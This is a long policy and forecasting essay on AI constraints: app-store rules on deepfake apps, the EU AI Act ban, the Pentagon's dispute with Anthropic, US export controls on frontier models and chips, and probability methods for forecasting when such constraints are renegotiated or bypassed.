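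Sherman dismisses the new rules as nearly meaningless because Apple already prohibited these apps. She is largely right about bait-and-switch apps, since the guidelines already banned hidden features and threatened to expel developers who used them. The change to the user content rule should help a little more, because chatbot developers will find it harder to argue that the rule covers what users post rather than what the AI makes. Neither change improves detection much. In early November, *Wired* reported on a network of more than 400 apps that people could use to make deepfakes.

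### Court rulings and rival stores

For reasons unrelated to deepfakes, courts and legislators have been reducing Apple's control over iPhone apps, mainly by letting developers take payments outside the App Store and letting other companies run their own app stores. Only the competing stores directly weaken Apple's ability to keep an app off the iPhone.

The American dispute over payments began in 2020, when Apple removed Fortnite for avoiding its 30% commission and the game's maker, Epic Games, sued. A court has since ordered Apple to let developers direct users to outside payment options, and in 2025 an appeals court refused to pause that order. That December, the appeals court upheld a finding that Apple had defied the court but allowed Apple to seek some commission on outside purchases. According to MacRumors, South Korea also ruled against Apple's payment rules in the fall of 2026.

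None of this prevents Apple from removing an app that breaks its content rules. It could even make removal slightly easier, since Apple has less to lose when it earns less from the app.

Rival stores are a more serious limit. The EU's Digital Markets Act requires Apple to allow competition, so developers there can offer iPhone apps through other marketplaces or from their own websites. In Japan they can use other marketplaces. (Android has long let people install apps from outside Google's store.) Apple still checks every such iPhone app, in a process it calls notarization, but applies only some of its guidelines. In the April 2026 text, notarization included the rules on accuracy, physical harm and hidden features, but not the general rules on offensive content, pornography and user content.

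If Apple had removed Grok from the App Store, xAI could probably still have offered it to European iPhone users through another marketplace. In October Apple extended its ban on apps that enable human trafficking or child exploitation to these outside channels. The ban might cover an app that makes sexual images of children, but apparently not one that makes them only of adults.

Pressure for competition gives Apple reasons both to enforce its rules strictly and to hold back. Apple wants to show judges and regulators that its store is safer, which is a reason to remove harmful apps. But each time it removes a competitor's app, it gives that competitor something to complain about in court. The first reason easily outweighs the second for Kromix, but the two were much closer for Grok.

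### The European ban

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, has banned nudification apps and AI-generated child sexual abuse material since December 2, 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). A developer who moves a banned tool from the App Store to a website or a rival marketplace, beyond Apple's reach, is still breaking the law.

The AI Act's penalties are also larger than Apple's. Apple can remove an app from its store, while the Act allows fines for prohibited practices of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. xAI now belongs to SpaceX, so 7% could be a very large sum.

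In the United States, the task still falls mostly to the stores and state officials. Federal law mainly targets people who publish such images and platforms that fail to take them down, rather than the apps that make them. In late November, the attorneys general of Virginia and Oregon sued SpaceX over Grok's sexualized images. Sherman's group and more than 50 others want the states to sue Apple and Google too. A successful suit would make it expensive for a store to keep selling such an app. So far, Apple has faced little besides bad publicity for doing so.

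The European ban should be harder to renegotiate than a store rule, because weakening it would take new legislation. But EU legislators do change their minds, and the amendment that added the ban also postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems until December 2027 and August 2028, according to *The National Law Review*. Enforcement also leaves room for bargaining. An app that only undresses people in images is easy to judge, but a general chatbot like Grok refuses most such requests and fulfills some. European officials will have to decide, as Apple did, how much improvement is enough.

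## The US government and Anthropic: terms of use and permission to release

In early 2026, the Department of Defense (which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) refused to keep accepting Anthropic's terms for US military use of its Claude models. The government moved to exclude Claude and made a deal with OpenAI. A few months later, the Commerce Department made Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. By mid-June, two assumptions that a forecaster could reasonably have made in January had proved wrong: that the Pentagon would keep working under terms it had already accepted, and that no American official could order a finished model off the market.

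### The two uses that Anthropic refused

US defense and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. The Pentagon cleared Anthropic for top secret work after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed an agreement worth up to $200 million with the company. Anthropic gave these agencies looser terms than it gave commercial customers. They could use Claude to analyze foreign intelligence and for offensive cyber operations, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. Judge Rita Lin set out these facts as undisputed in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the fullest public account of the dispute between Anthropic and the government.

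In fall 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform, and the Pentagon asked for it to be available "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Amodei, its chief executive, argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law did not anticipate, so a legal use could still do what the restriction was meant to prevent. He also thought Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, where a mistake could be grave. On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" clause, which made it harder for his negotiators to give Anthropic an exception.

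Anthropic's restrictions were only written terms. After it delivered a model, it could not alter the model or shut it down, and it could not see the Pentagon's prompts, so it might never have learned of a violation. The Pentagon had Claude in much the same way that Microsoft had GPT-4 before the India test. Anthropic's leverage was that it could decline to supply the next model.

Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, described a more intrusive arrangement. He said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to get an exception to either restriction. Anthropic apparently meant this as a concession, but Michael's objection was serious because a commander can't reasonably wait for a company to answer the phone during an attack. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other role in military operations.

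### A deadline and a penalty

Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said he had many other vendors who "would never hold any veto power" over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the government, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. The second threat was hard to reconcile with the first, because it implied that the government needed a company he was threatening to label too dangerous to use.

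Amodei refused on February 26. He had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. At 3:47 p.m. on February 27, before the deadline passed, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and barred every company that does business with the military from any commercial activity with Anthropic. He accused the company of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military".

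Within hours, OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon to provide AI on classified systems. Hegseth's January order required an "any lawful use" clause in contracts of this kind, so OpenAI presumably accepted one. OpenAI and the Pentagon also reportedly agreed on a "safety layer", which Amodei dismissed as "safety theater" in a leaked memo to his staff, though he had an obvious interest in belittling a competitor's deal. It is unclear from Lin's account whether OpenAI's safeguards would stop either of the uses Anthropic refused.

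Negotiations continued even after Hegseth formally signed the designation on March 3. The next day, Michael wrote to Amodei about the latest contract draft, "I think we are very close here". Lin found this hard to reconcile with Michael's March 2 memo, which called Anthropic an unacceptable threat to national security.

### Two laws and two courts

Hegseth relied on two procurement laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. One law, from 2010, lets the defense secretary exclude a supplier from national security systems if an adversary might sabotage or subvert those systems. The other is the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018.

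Anthropic won the San Francisco case, which concerned the 2010 law. Judge Lin temporarily blocked the government's measures on March 26, adding that the Pentagon did not have to use Claude and could lawfully switch to other suppliers (Lin, 2026). The Pentagon's technology chief said the ban still stood despite the order, according to Breaking Defense (2026). On August 27, Lin ruled that the government had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied it a fair process. By then, the government's lawyers had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque, and were arguing mainly that the government could not trust the company.

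Anthropic has so far lost its Washington case, which concerns the 2018 law. In April the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, declined to suspend the designation. The judges thought the financial harm to one company mattered less than keeping courts out of the military's choice of AI suppliers during a war, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On September 25 the court upheld the designation two to one. Judge Gregory Katsas found "ample support" for the Pentagon's conclusion that keeping Claude in its systems was a national security risk under the statute, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

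On October 13 Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The request was still pending in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to grant it, because that court has reversed rulings in favor of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small sample, but forecasters should not treat the September ruling as final.

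For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and out of the work that contractors do for it. Lin's ruling removed the broader penalties, including the ban on contractors' unrelated business with Anthropic. Apart from the damaging label, the remaining measures achieve only a little more than any large buyer could by ending a contract.

Joel Thayer, who filed a brief on the government's side, defends the designation in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026). He accepts that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but he thinks a supplier of essential AI creates operational uncertainty if it keeps control over lawful military uses. This is a good reason for the Pentagon to choose another supplier, but a weaker reason to stop a company that sells to the Pentagon from using Claude in its other work.

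### What one supplier's refusal can do

A buyer needs only one willing supplier, so a single supplier's refusal may not stop it. Under the shared "start switch" for training runs that Sastry and colleagues described, every signer has to agree, so one refusal is enough to stop a run. If four parties each have a 70% chance of refusing and decide independently, there is about a 99% chance that at least one refuses, which would stop the run, but only about a 24% chance that all four refuse, which would leave the buyer without a supplier.

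- If all four must approve, the chance that at least one refuses is 1 − 0.3⁴, or about 99%.
- If any one of them can supply the product, the chance that all four refuse is 0.7⁴, or about 24%.

Each supplier can also see what happened to the others, so their decisions are not really independent. If the penalties against Anthropic lowered each supplier's chance of refusing to 40%, the chance that all four refuse would fall below 3%. The Pentagon could replace Anthropic without punishing it, but Lin concluded that officials wanted to make a public example of the company. The main use of such an example is to influence the next supplier.

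The September ruling may add to this effect. The Computer and Communications Industry Association, which supported Anthropic in court, warns in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that more kinds of conduct can now count as a supply chain risk. Anthropic told the court it could lose hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars in contracts. A supplier that expected to lose only the Pentagon's business now has to consider losing other customers too.

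Anthropic's refusal still had some effect. The Pentagon needed about six months to transition away from Claude, so it evidently could not replace the model immediately. The dispute also turned a contract clause into a national controversy, and employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief on Anthropic's side. But the refusal could not keep the military from using a different model for the same purposes. Forecasts of whether the US will use AI for domestic surveillance should therefore be based on the law and the least restrictive capable supplier, with little weight given to the strictest one.

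A supplier has more leverage when the alternatives are clearly worse. In April, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company gave it only to selected organizations. According to news reports in the court record, the National Security Agency (NSA) and NASA were soon using it, although Trump had ordered every agency to stop using Anthropic's products. On April 17, Amodei and senior White House officials discussed working together on Mythos.

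### The voluntary framework

Because of Mythos, the White House also decided that it needed to see powerful models before the public did. Trump had promised on his first day in office to free AI from government constraints. Fifteen months later, Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) described his White House as preparing to become a "gatekeeper" for the most powerful models.

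Trump was due to sign an executive order in front of technology executives, but the White House canceled the ceremony a few hours beforehand, reportedly after phone calls from David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, and other technology leaders. According to an analysis in Lawfare, some critics feared that a voluntary review could become licensing. Twelve days after the cancellation, on June 2, Trump signed a version that cut the government's early access from 90 days to 30.

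Under Executive Order 14409, a group led by the NSA would write a "voluntary framework". The government would test a model against benchmarks that may stay classified and designate it a "covered frontier model" if its capabilities were high enough. The developer would then give the government access for up to 30 days before release. The developer would also work with officials and "select trusted partners" to protect critical infrastructure, according to the law firm Paul Weiss. A bank or a power company could then fix its software before attackers got the model.

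The order also states that it does not authorize any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) points out that the same section sets up much of what a mandatory system would need, most importantly a government test for when a model is dangerous. An analysis in Just Security argued that Trump could not lawfully have required licenses without a statute, and that the courts would quickly have stopped him.

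On June 12, the Commerce Department found a statute it could use to restrict model releases. Nine days earlier, a careful reader of the order could have predicted that developers would stay free to release their models.

### The June 12 letter

On June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class as Mythos for general use. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company shut down both Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all customers on the evening of Friday, June 12. Anthropic had dropped its promise of an automatic pause in February, but a letter from Commerce Secretary Lutnick led it to take its best models offline the same day.

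The letter was an "is-informed letter", which BIS uses to tell one company that a particular product needs an export license and which takes effect without a public rule. HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls* identifies the legal basis as a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* adds that the government and Anthropic disagreed about a jailbreak (a way around a model's safeguards) that adversaries might have exploited.

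An export control led to a shutdown inside the United States because sharing controlled technology with a foreign national can legally count as an export to that person's home country, even if it happens in California. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that Anthropic needed a license before it could give access to any foreign person anywhere, including its own employees. Anthropic presumably had no quick way to check every user's nationality. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that Anthropic cut off all customers to make sure it complied.

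Mayer Brown calls applying export controls to AI models and access to them unprecedented. BIS had long maintained that renting out computing power was not an export, yet it required a license for a foreigner's use of Claude over the internet. A company that relied on that position would have had little warning of the license requirement.

Commerce first allowed Anthropic to restore access for specific trusted partners. Lutnick then withdrew the controls. In a statement quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, he cited BIS's evaluation of the risk the models "now presented" of reaching the wrong hands. The models returned on July 1, after 19 days. This was probably a renegotiation, since Anthropic had worked with the government in the meantime, but the public doesn't know what Anthropic changed or promised.

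### GPT-5.6

On June 26, without waiting for a letter, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. OpenAI said the government had requested this, and Altman introduced the news on social media with the words "Bad news". The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* quotes both statements and a July 8 Axios report that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch.

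The delay lasted about 12 days, and no law appears to have required it. OpenAI was not following the voluntary framework either, because officials did not finish writing it until August.

Within two weeks of the June 12 letter, the government also held back OpenAI, which was on good terms with the Pentagon. This suggests that officials were worried about the models themselves. Critics have reason to suspect that the letter continued the Pentagon's feud with Anthropic, given what Trump and Hegseth had said about the company in February. The feud may still help to explain why Anthropic got an order and OpenAI got a request.

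### Whether this amounts to licensing

Adam Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026), an October article for Lawfare, calls the result a de facto licensing system. His Center for American Progress article makes the argument in more detail. He concedes that no single step created a licensing regime. But the government punished one developer on June 12, and two weeks later another developer held back its model when asked, then waited for approval. A company in that position can't treat the next request as optional. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank on the right, reached much the same conclusion in *What Should Be Done* (2026) on the day of the GPT-5.6 announcement.

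The administration says that early access is voluntary and that the order rules out mandatory licensing. It can also say that the June letter was a temporary export control on two models, which it lifted when the risk fell. This is accurate as a description of the law, since no statute or published rule requires an American developer to get permission before releasing a model at home.

| Government action | Legal basis | What it blocked | Status in early December 2026 |
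|---|---|---|---|
| Supply chain designation under the 2010 law | Defense procurement law | Claude in national security systems | Struck down in August |
| Supply chain designation under the 2018 law | Federal procurement law | Claude in the Pentagon's systems, including contractors' work on them | Upheld in September; rehearing requested |
| Framework for early access | Executive order | Nothing, formally | Completed in August but unpublished |
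| June 12 letter | Export control law | Access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by foreign nationals | Withdrawn after 19 days |
| Request to OpenAI | None made public | Broad release of GPT-5.6 | Lifted on July 8 |

The disagreement depends on what would happen to a developer that refused. If it could release its model without penalty, Conner would be wrong, but no developer is publicly known to have tested this since June. OpenAI has not said that it complied out of fear, and it may have shared some of the government's concerns. Still, Conner's description is the better guide to how companies will behave, because a developer planning a launch now has to allow for a government objection, regardless of the order's terms on licensing.

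Ordinary licensing would be easier to forecast because applicants can read the criteria and can usually appeal a refusal. The White House has published neither the framework nor the benchmarks. The AI Now Institute reports that only the participating companies, which include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, can see the details. Conner's list of open questions includes which models the framework covers and whether companies may share covered models with foreign governments. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) reports that Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, sued in September to enforce its request for the document. *The Information* reported in early November that the administration was still refusing to release information about it.

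Some secrecy is defensible, because a published list of dangerous capabilities could help attackers. But the government could keep its test questions secret and still publish who decides, how long a review may take and how a developer can object. Conner warns that without such rules, a president could give early access to only one political party, or delay a company while approving a competitor in which his family had invested. He still wants Congress to let the executive branch restrict a dangerous model temporarily, subject to disclosure, court review and possibly an override by Congress.

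### Forecasting a decision that one official can make

A forecast based on the text of the executive order would have been wrong ten days after Trump signed it, and a forecast on June 13 that the government would keep Anthropic's best models off the market for months would have been wrong by July 1. Even someone who understood the technology well could have made both mistakes, because a few officials could impose the restriction without consulting anyone and lift it just as easily. The know-your-customer rule for cloud companies, by contrast, had to go through public comment and stalled as a proposal.

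Discretion of this kind makes forecasts less certain in both directions. After phone calls that led it to cancel the May ceremony, the White House cut early access from 90 days to 30. Different callers might have stopped the order or strengthened it. Forecasters can watch for a new model with alarming capabilities or a public dispute with a developer, since either makes intervention more likely. But they could not have predicted from these signs that Commerce would use export law, or that it would back down in less than three weeks.

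The events of June should hardly change a forecast of how capable American models will be at the end of 2027, because the delays were only 12 and 19 days. They should change a forecast of whether the US government would stop the release of a model it considered dangerous by a lot, because in May there was no example of it doing so. That forecast should change less for a model whose developer has already published the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), because an export letter cannot recall copies that people have downloaded.

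## Putting renegotiation into a forecast

A forecaster who can't predict an official's next decision can still say which refusals a number depends on, estimate how likely they are to last, and work out what follows if they don't. Forecasts of AI compute are a good place to try this, because several state a condition and enough time has passed to check some of them.

### Published forecasts and their conditions

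AI 2027, a scenario published in April 2025 by the nonprofit AI Futures Project, describes AI becoming far more capable than people by the end of 2027. In *Compute Forecast*, Dean (2025) estimated that the world's stock of AI chips would grow from 10 million H100-equivalents in early 2025 to 100 million in December 2027, with China's share staying at about 12%. He mentioned a condition for this forecast in passing, writing that the share of China's four largest technology companies would slip only from 9% to 8% because "US export controls stay poorly enforced".

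The condition held at least through 2025. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of that year, roughly a third of the country's AI compute. Dean projected a world total of 18 million H100-equivalents for the end of 2025, close to ChinaTalk's later count of roughly 20 million, of which Chinese companies had access to 14%.

His condition covered enforcement of the rules but not changes to them. *Why America Wins*, a follow-up article from the AI Futures Project, lists poor enforcement among its "conservative assumptions" and says America's lead would widen if any of them proved wrong. That holds if enforcement turns out to be stricter, but the rules themselves can also be loosened. Trump's December 2025 offer to license the H200 could have narrowed the lead without any smuggling.

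The AI Futures Project has since lowered its forecast of growth in world compute, according to Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a later scenario that builds on Dean's work. An earlier draft by Europe 2031 gives the group's new shares for China as 11% in 2026 and about 16% by the end of the decade. Anyone comparing these figures with the original forecast has to check the units, because Dean's 12% is a share of processing power and the new 11% is probably a share of electrical power. Chinese chips use more electricity for the same work, so China's share is larger when measured by power. Europe 2031 estimates it at 11.5% of the world total in gigawatts but only about 5% in H100-equivalents.

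Epoch AI stated the condition of its 2026 forecast for Huawei next to the number. The summary in its *Geopolitics of AI* puts Huawei's output of AI computing power at less than 4% of Nvidia's in 2026, a share that could be around 1% by 2028 "without access to ...". This memory is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside a processor and supply it with data.

That condition was false in 2026. Epoch AI estimated that Huawei would make 1.5 million AI chips that year and that about 510,000 of them would use foreign HBM, which Chinese companies had stockpiled before a US ban or smuggled in afterward. The stockpile should run out in 2026, so the condition is more plausible for 2028. Epoch AI also estimated that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much HBM as Chinese factories could supply to it in 2028, at a cost of more than $40 billion, it would reach only about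 11% of Nvidia's output. Epoch AI updated the report in September 2026 and still gives the 1% figure. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire's article for the Council on Foreign Relations, had similarly put Huawei's output at 4% of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2% in 2027.

During the debate over H200 exports, analysts made separate forecasts for different policy decisions. IFP, a Washington think tank, estimated that the United States would get 21 to 49 times as much new AI computing power as China if China received no American chips, legally or otherwise. With unlimited H200 sales, the advantage would shrink to between 1.2 and 6.7 times. In the brief *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China*, IAPS, another think tank, estimated that sales of 890,000 H200s, the most that the US rules would allow, would raise China's total processing power by more than 250% over its projected level for 2026.

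IAPS noted that Nvidia could easily sell the 890,000 if BIS approved the license applications. BIS approved sales to ten companies, but Beijing let in at most about a tenth of that number. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) had warned in February that Beijing might approve imports selectively.

### Adding the branch where the gate fails

Dean and Epoch AI said what would have to stay true for their main numbers to hold, but neither said how likely that was. A forecaster who is willing to guess can combine the two branches:

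P(outcome) = P(holds) × P(outcome if it holds) + P(fails) × P(outcome if it fails)

Suppose a company wants to train a very large model by 2029 and a licensing office is refusing it chips. A forecaster gives the company a 10% chance if the office keeps refusing and a 60% chance if it relents, and thinks the two outcomes are equally likely. The forecast should then be 0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 60%, or 35%. Publishing 10% with a footnote about the licensing office wouldn't be false, but most readers would come away with a number that is much too low.

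The branches in this example are 50 percentage points apart, so each extra 10 points of doubt that the gate will hold adds 5 points to the forecast. To justify a forecast below 15%, the forecaster would have to be more than 90% sure that the office will keep refusing.

Some conditions hardly change a forecast. If there were a 5% chance (an illustrative figure) of the enormous smuggling operation that Epoch AI describes, Huawei's expected output in 2028 would rise from 1% of Nvidia's to 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 11%, or 1.5%. Huawei is far behind with or without the smuggling, so a forecaster could leave the possibility in a footnote. But IFP's scenarios are so far apart that a forecast for the H200 is close to useless without some estimate of which one will happen.

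Selling the H200 in China also required approval from two governments. Suppose, again with illustrative numbers, that a forecaster in late 2025 saw an 80% chance that Washington would license large sales and, if it did, a 30% chance that Beijing would let the chips in. The chance of both is 0.8 × 0.3, or 24%. Ignoring smaller deliveries, China's expected gain under IAPS's figures would be 24% of 250%, or about 60%. A forecaster who considered only Washington's decision would have expected a gain of 80% of 250%, or 200%.

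The second probability in such a chain should assume that the first event has happened, and take into account why. If Washington relaxes controls on one chip as part of a trade truce, it is probably more willing to relax other controls too. Multiplying the probabilities of each event considered separately would miss this.

A forecast that omits the second branch implicitly assigns it a probability of zero, which is also an invented number. The objection that all these probabilities are invented is reasonable, but it applies to that forecast too.

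### What makes renegotiation or bypass likely

A deal is possible when the constrained party values lifting a constraint more than the gatekeeper values keeping it. The constrained party gains from bypassing the constraint when the value it places on lifting it exceeds the cost of switching to another route plus the expected penalty (the size of the penalty times the chance of incurring it).

The two tests affect each other. The developer in the earlier example wants to get out of its promise to one cloud company. Getting out is worth $5 billion to the developer, and the promise is worth $2 billion to the cloud company. The figures are illustrative.

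Now suppose a rival cloud offers to serve the developer under a doubtful reading of the contract. Switching would cost $1.5 billion, and the developer sees a 20% chance that a court will make it pay the cloud company $5 billion in damages, an expected penalty of $1 billion. Bypassing the contract is worth $5 billion to the developer and has an expected cost of $2.5 billion, so it is profitable.

The developer will therefore offer at most $2.5 billion for permission. If the cloud company refuses, the developer will leave anyway, and the cloud company will lose the $2 billion that the promise was worth. It can then expect only $1 billion from the court, less its legal costs. So the range for a deal falls from $2–5 billion to $1–2.5 billion. A credible bypass makes a renegotiation more likely and cheaper, which is roughly what Microsoft experienced between October 2025 and April 2026.

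If the chance of damages were 80%, the expected penalty would be $4 billion and bypass would cost $5.5 billion. The developer would be better off keeping its promise or paying the original price.

Outsiders can rarely observe these values directly, but they can often tell when they change. OpenAI's financing deadline raised the value of Microsoft's consent, and Microsoft's investment in Anthropic lowered the value of exclusivity to Microsoft. Prices can also help outsiders estimate these values. The AI Futures Project tentatively estimated in 2025 that compute cost Chinese companies about 60% more than it would have without the controls. By that estimate, the controls were working more like a heavy tax than a ban.

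Better enforcement would raise the tax. AI Futures Project cites a recommendation to spend an extra $57 million on enforcement, including $12 million for a registry of AI chips and random inspections. This is a small sum next to the value of the chips, so a forecaster should watch whether Congress provides it.

Forecasters can easily overlook a party to a renegotiation. A forecaster in early 2025 might have compared only Nvidia's lost sales with Washington's security worries, and missed that Beijing could offer rare earths in exchange for Nvidia's export license. Commerce Secretary Lutnick later described the H20 decision as such an exchange, according to SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*.

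Passing the test doesn't guarantee a deal. The law may forbid the obvious payment, or a third party may have to consent. In 2025 the attorneys general could still have stopped OpenAI's recapitalization after Microsoft had agreed to it.

### Several gates and one way around them

A forecaster who counts safeguards may underestimate the risk that all of them fail. Suppose a licensing office, the manufacturer's check on the buyer and a customs inspection would each stop a restricted chip 80% of the time. If the three work independently, the chance of the chip getting past all of them is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%.

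But suppose there is also a 50% chance that the buyer can rent the same chips in another country, which avoids all three. The chance of getting the computing power by at least one route is now 1 − (0.992 × 0.5), or 50.4%. These numbers are also illustrative.

| Change | Chance that the buyer gets the computing power |
|---|---|
| Three gates on shipments, no rental route | 0.8% |
| Three gates, rental route open half the time | 50.4% |
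| Add a fourth gate on shipments | 50.1% |
| Keep three gates, but cut the rental route to 25% | 25.6% |

The fourth gate takes time and money to run and achieves almost nothing. Stricter thresholds for chips shipped to China had the same weakness as long as Chinese developers could rent chips in Malaysia.

Assuming that the gates are independent also overstates how strong they are together. One government may control two or three of them, and its leader can open all of those with a single decision.

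### Extrapolating from a period of control

In 1976 the American economist Robert Lucas criticized governments for choosing policies with statistical models of past behavior, because people may behave differently once a policy changes. In the past data, unemployment tended to be low when inflation was high, which suggested that a government could keep unemployment down permanently by accepting more inflation. Lucas argued that this wouldn't work, because once workers and companies expect higher inflation, they build it into wages and prices, and it no longer keeps unemployment down.

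This is now called the Lucas critique, and it applies to any trend from a period when an export control was in force. Huawei's output of AI chips rose from 800,000 in 2025 to an estimated 1.5 million in 2026. That trend reflects a one-time response to the American ban on HBM. Chinese companies expected the ban and bought about 13 million stacks in the last months of 2024, and Huawei used up much of that stockpile in 2025. Extending the trend would give nearly 3 million chips in 2027. Epoch AI instead modeled how much HBM Chinese factories could make, and found that this would support about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028, hardly more than Huawei's 2026 total in the same units.

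Lifting a control doesn't necessarily restore the behavior that came before it. *Acceleration or Autonomy*, by Wang and Delach, describes how Chinese commentators responded when Washington allowed H200 chip sales to China. They argued over whether companies should buy the chips to speed up AI development or reject them to build up domestic suppliers. They had much less reason to argue about this before 2022. Chinese engineers had also learned to get more out of scarce chips, for example by processing many users' requests together, and they will still know how to do this if chips become plentiful.

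Some behavior hardly changed, though. SemiAnalysis reported that DeepSeek still ran most of its work for users on Western hardware and that using Huawei chips had delayed the training of its next model. But a forecast based only on demand for Western hardware would have been wrong in 2026, because Beijing limited purchases.

Forecasts about rules that use a threshold have a similar problem. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, estimated that between 103 and 306 models would pass the EU AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ training operations by the end of 2028. A developer may train just below the threshold to avoid the Act's requirements, so the rule could lower the count. Kumar and Manning also considered the higher threshold in the US AI Diffusion Rule, which the Trump administration abandoned the month after their paper appeared. A count of large models is still useful,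 but it no longer predicts how many models American rules will cover.

The critique implies that a relationship may break, but not which way it will go. A forecaster can separate quantities that depend mostly on physics or existing factories from those that depend on people's choices. If Washington issues a license, the share of defective chips from a given machine won't change, but the number of production lines that a Chinese memory maker devotes to HBM could change a great deal. Epoch AI's forecast depends on both quantities.

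### Constraints that nobody writes about

Microsoft's exclusivity, Anthropic's promise to pause and the H20 ban are famous because they changed. Journalists rarely write about a cloud contract that both sides kept. Cases chosen this way can make veto points look less durable than they are, and they can't supply a base rate. Estimating one would require listing every important constraint in force on a certain date, say January 1, 2023, and checking how many had changed three years later, though nobody seems to have done this for AI.

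The ban on selling extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines to China would belong on that list as a constraint that has largely held. Chipmakers use these machines, which only ASML makes, to print the smallest features on the most advanced chips. The Dutch government has withheld permission to ship them to China since 2019, after pressure from the US government, and ASML is not known to have delivered any.

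In late 2026 SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, still relied on older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines. Its best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimeter, about half as many as the TSMC process that Nvidia uses for its next generation of chips. Epoch AI expects SMIC to get no further than 5-nanometer-class chips before the end of the decade, and expects China's own extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines to arrive only after 2030.

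The bargaining and bypass tests help explain why this control has lasted. ASML is the only seller, and its machines are too large and too dependent on regular servicing to smuggle easily. The American and Dutch governments would probably both have to agree before ASML could ship one. The closest thing to renting a machine is paying TSMC to make the chips, and the American government restricts that too.

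Chinese companies have still found partial ways around the control, at a cost.

- **Buying the output.** In 2024 Huawei got about $500 million of wafers from TSMC through another company, Sophgo.
- **Using the older machines more.** SMIC can print finer patterns by exposing a wafer several times, but this slows production and raises costs.
- **Stacking chips.** Huawei plans to put one layer of transistors on top of another. China can still import many of the machines this requires, but Huawei doesn't expect to use the technique in its AI chips until 2030.

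Washington may tighten the control further through the MATCH Act, and IFP has argued for barring the more advanced DUV machines as well. But governments could also bargain with the control. Europe 2031 imagines, in an alternative ending, that European governments use their position in the chip supply chain to get more American chips. If the Dutch government can bargain with its export licenses, it has a reason to reconsider them. Beijing could also offer rare earths to either side. A forecaster might reasonably give this control a much better chance of lasting until 2030 than the H20 ban had, but not treat it as certain to last.

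### Failing late

A constraint that eventually fails may still have been worth having. If the risk is constant, a gate with an even chance of failing within three years has about a 21% chance of failing each year. With the earlier branches of 10% and 60%, the forecast depends on the period it covers.

| Years ahead | Chance that the gate still holds | Chance of the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79% | 20% |
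| 3 | 50% | 35% |
| 6 | 25% | 48% |

This is simplified, because the company would also have more time to succeed in each branch, but it shows why a forecast needs a date. "The controls will fail" and "the controls will hold through 2027" can both be good forecasts, because the controls could fail after 2027.

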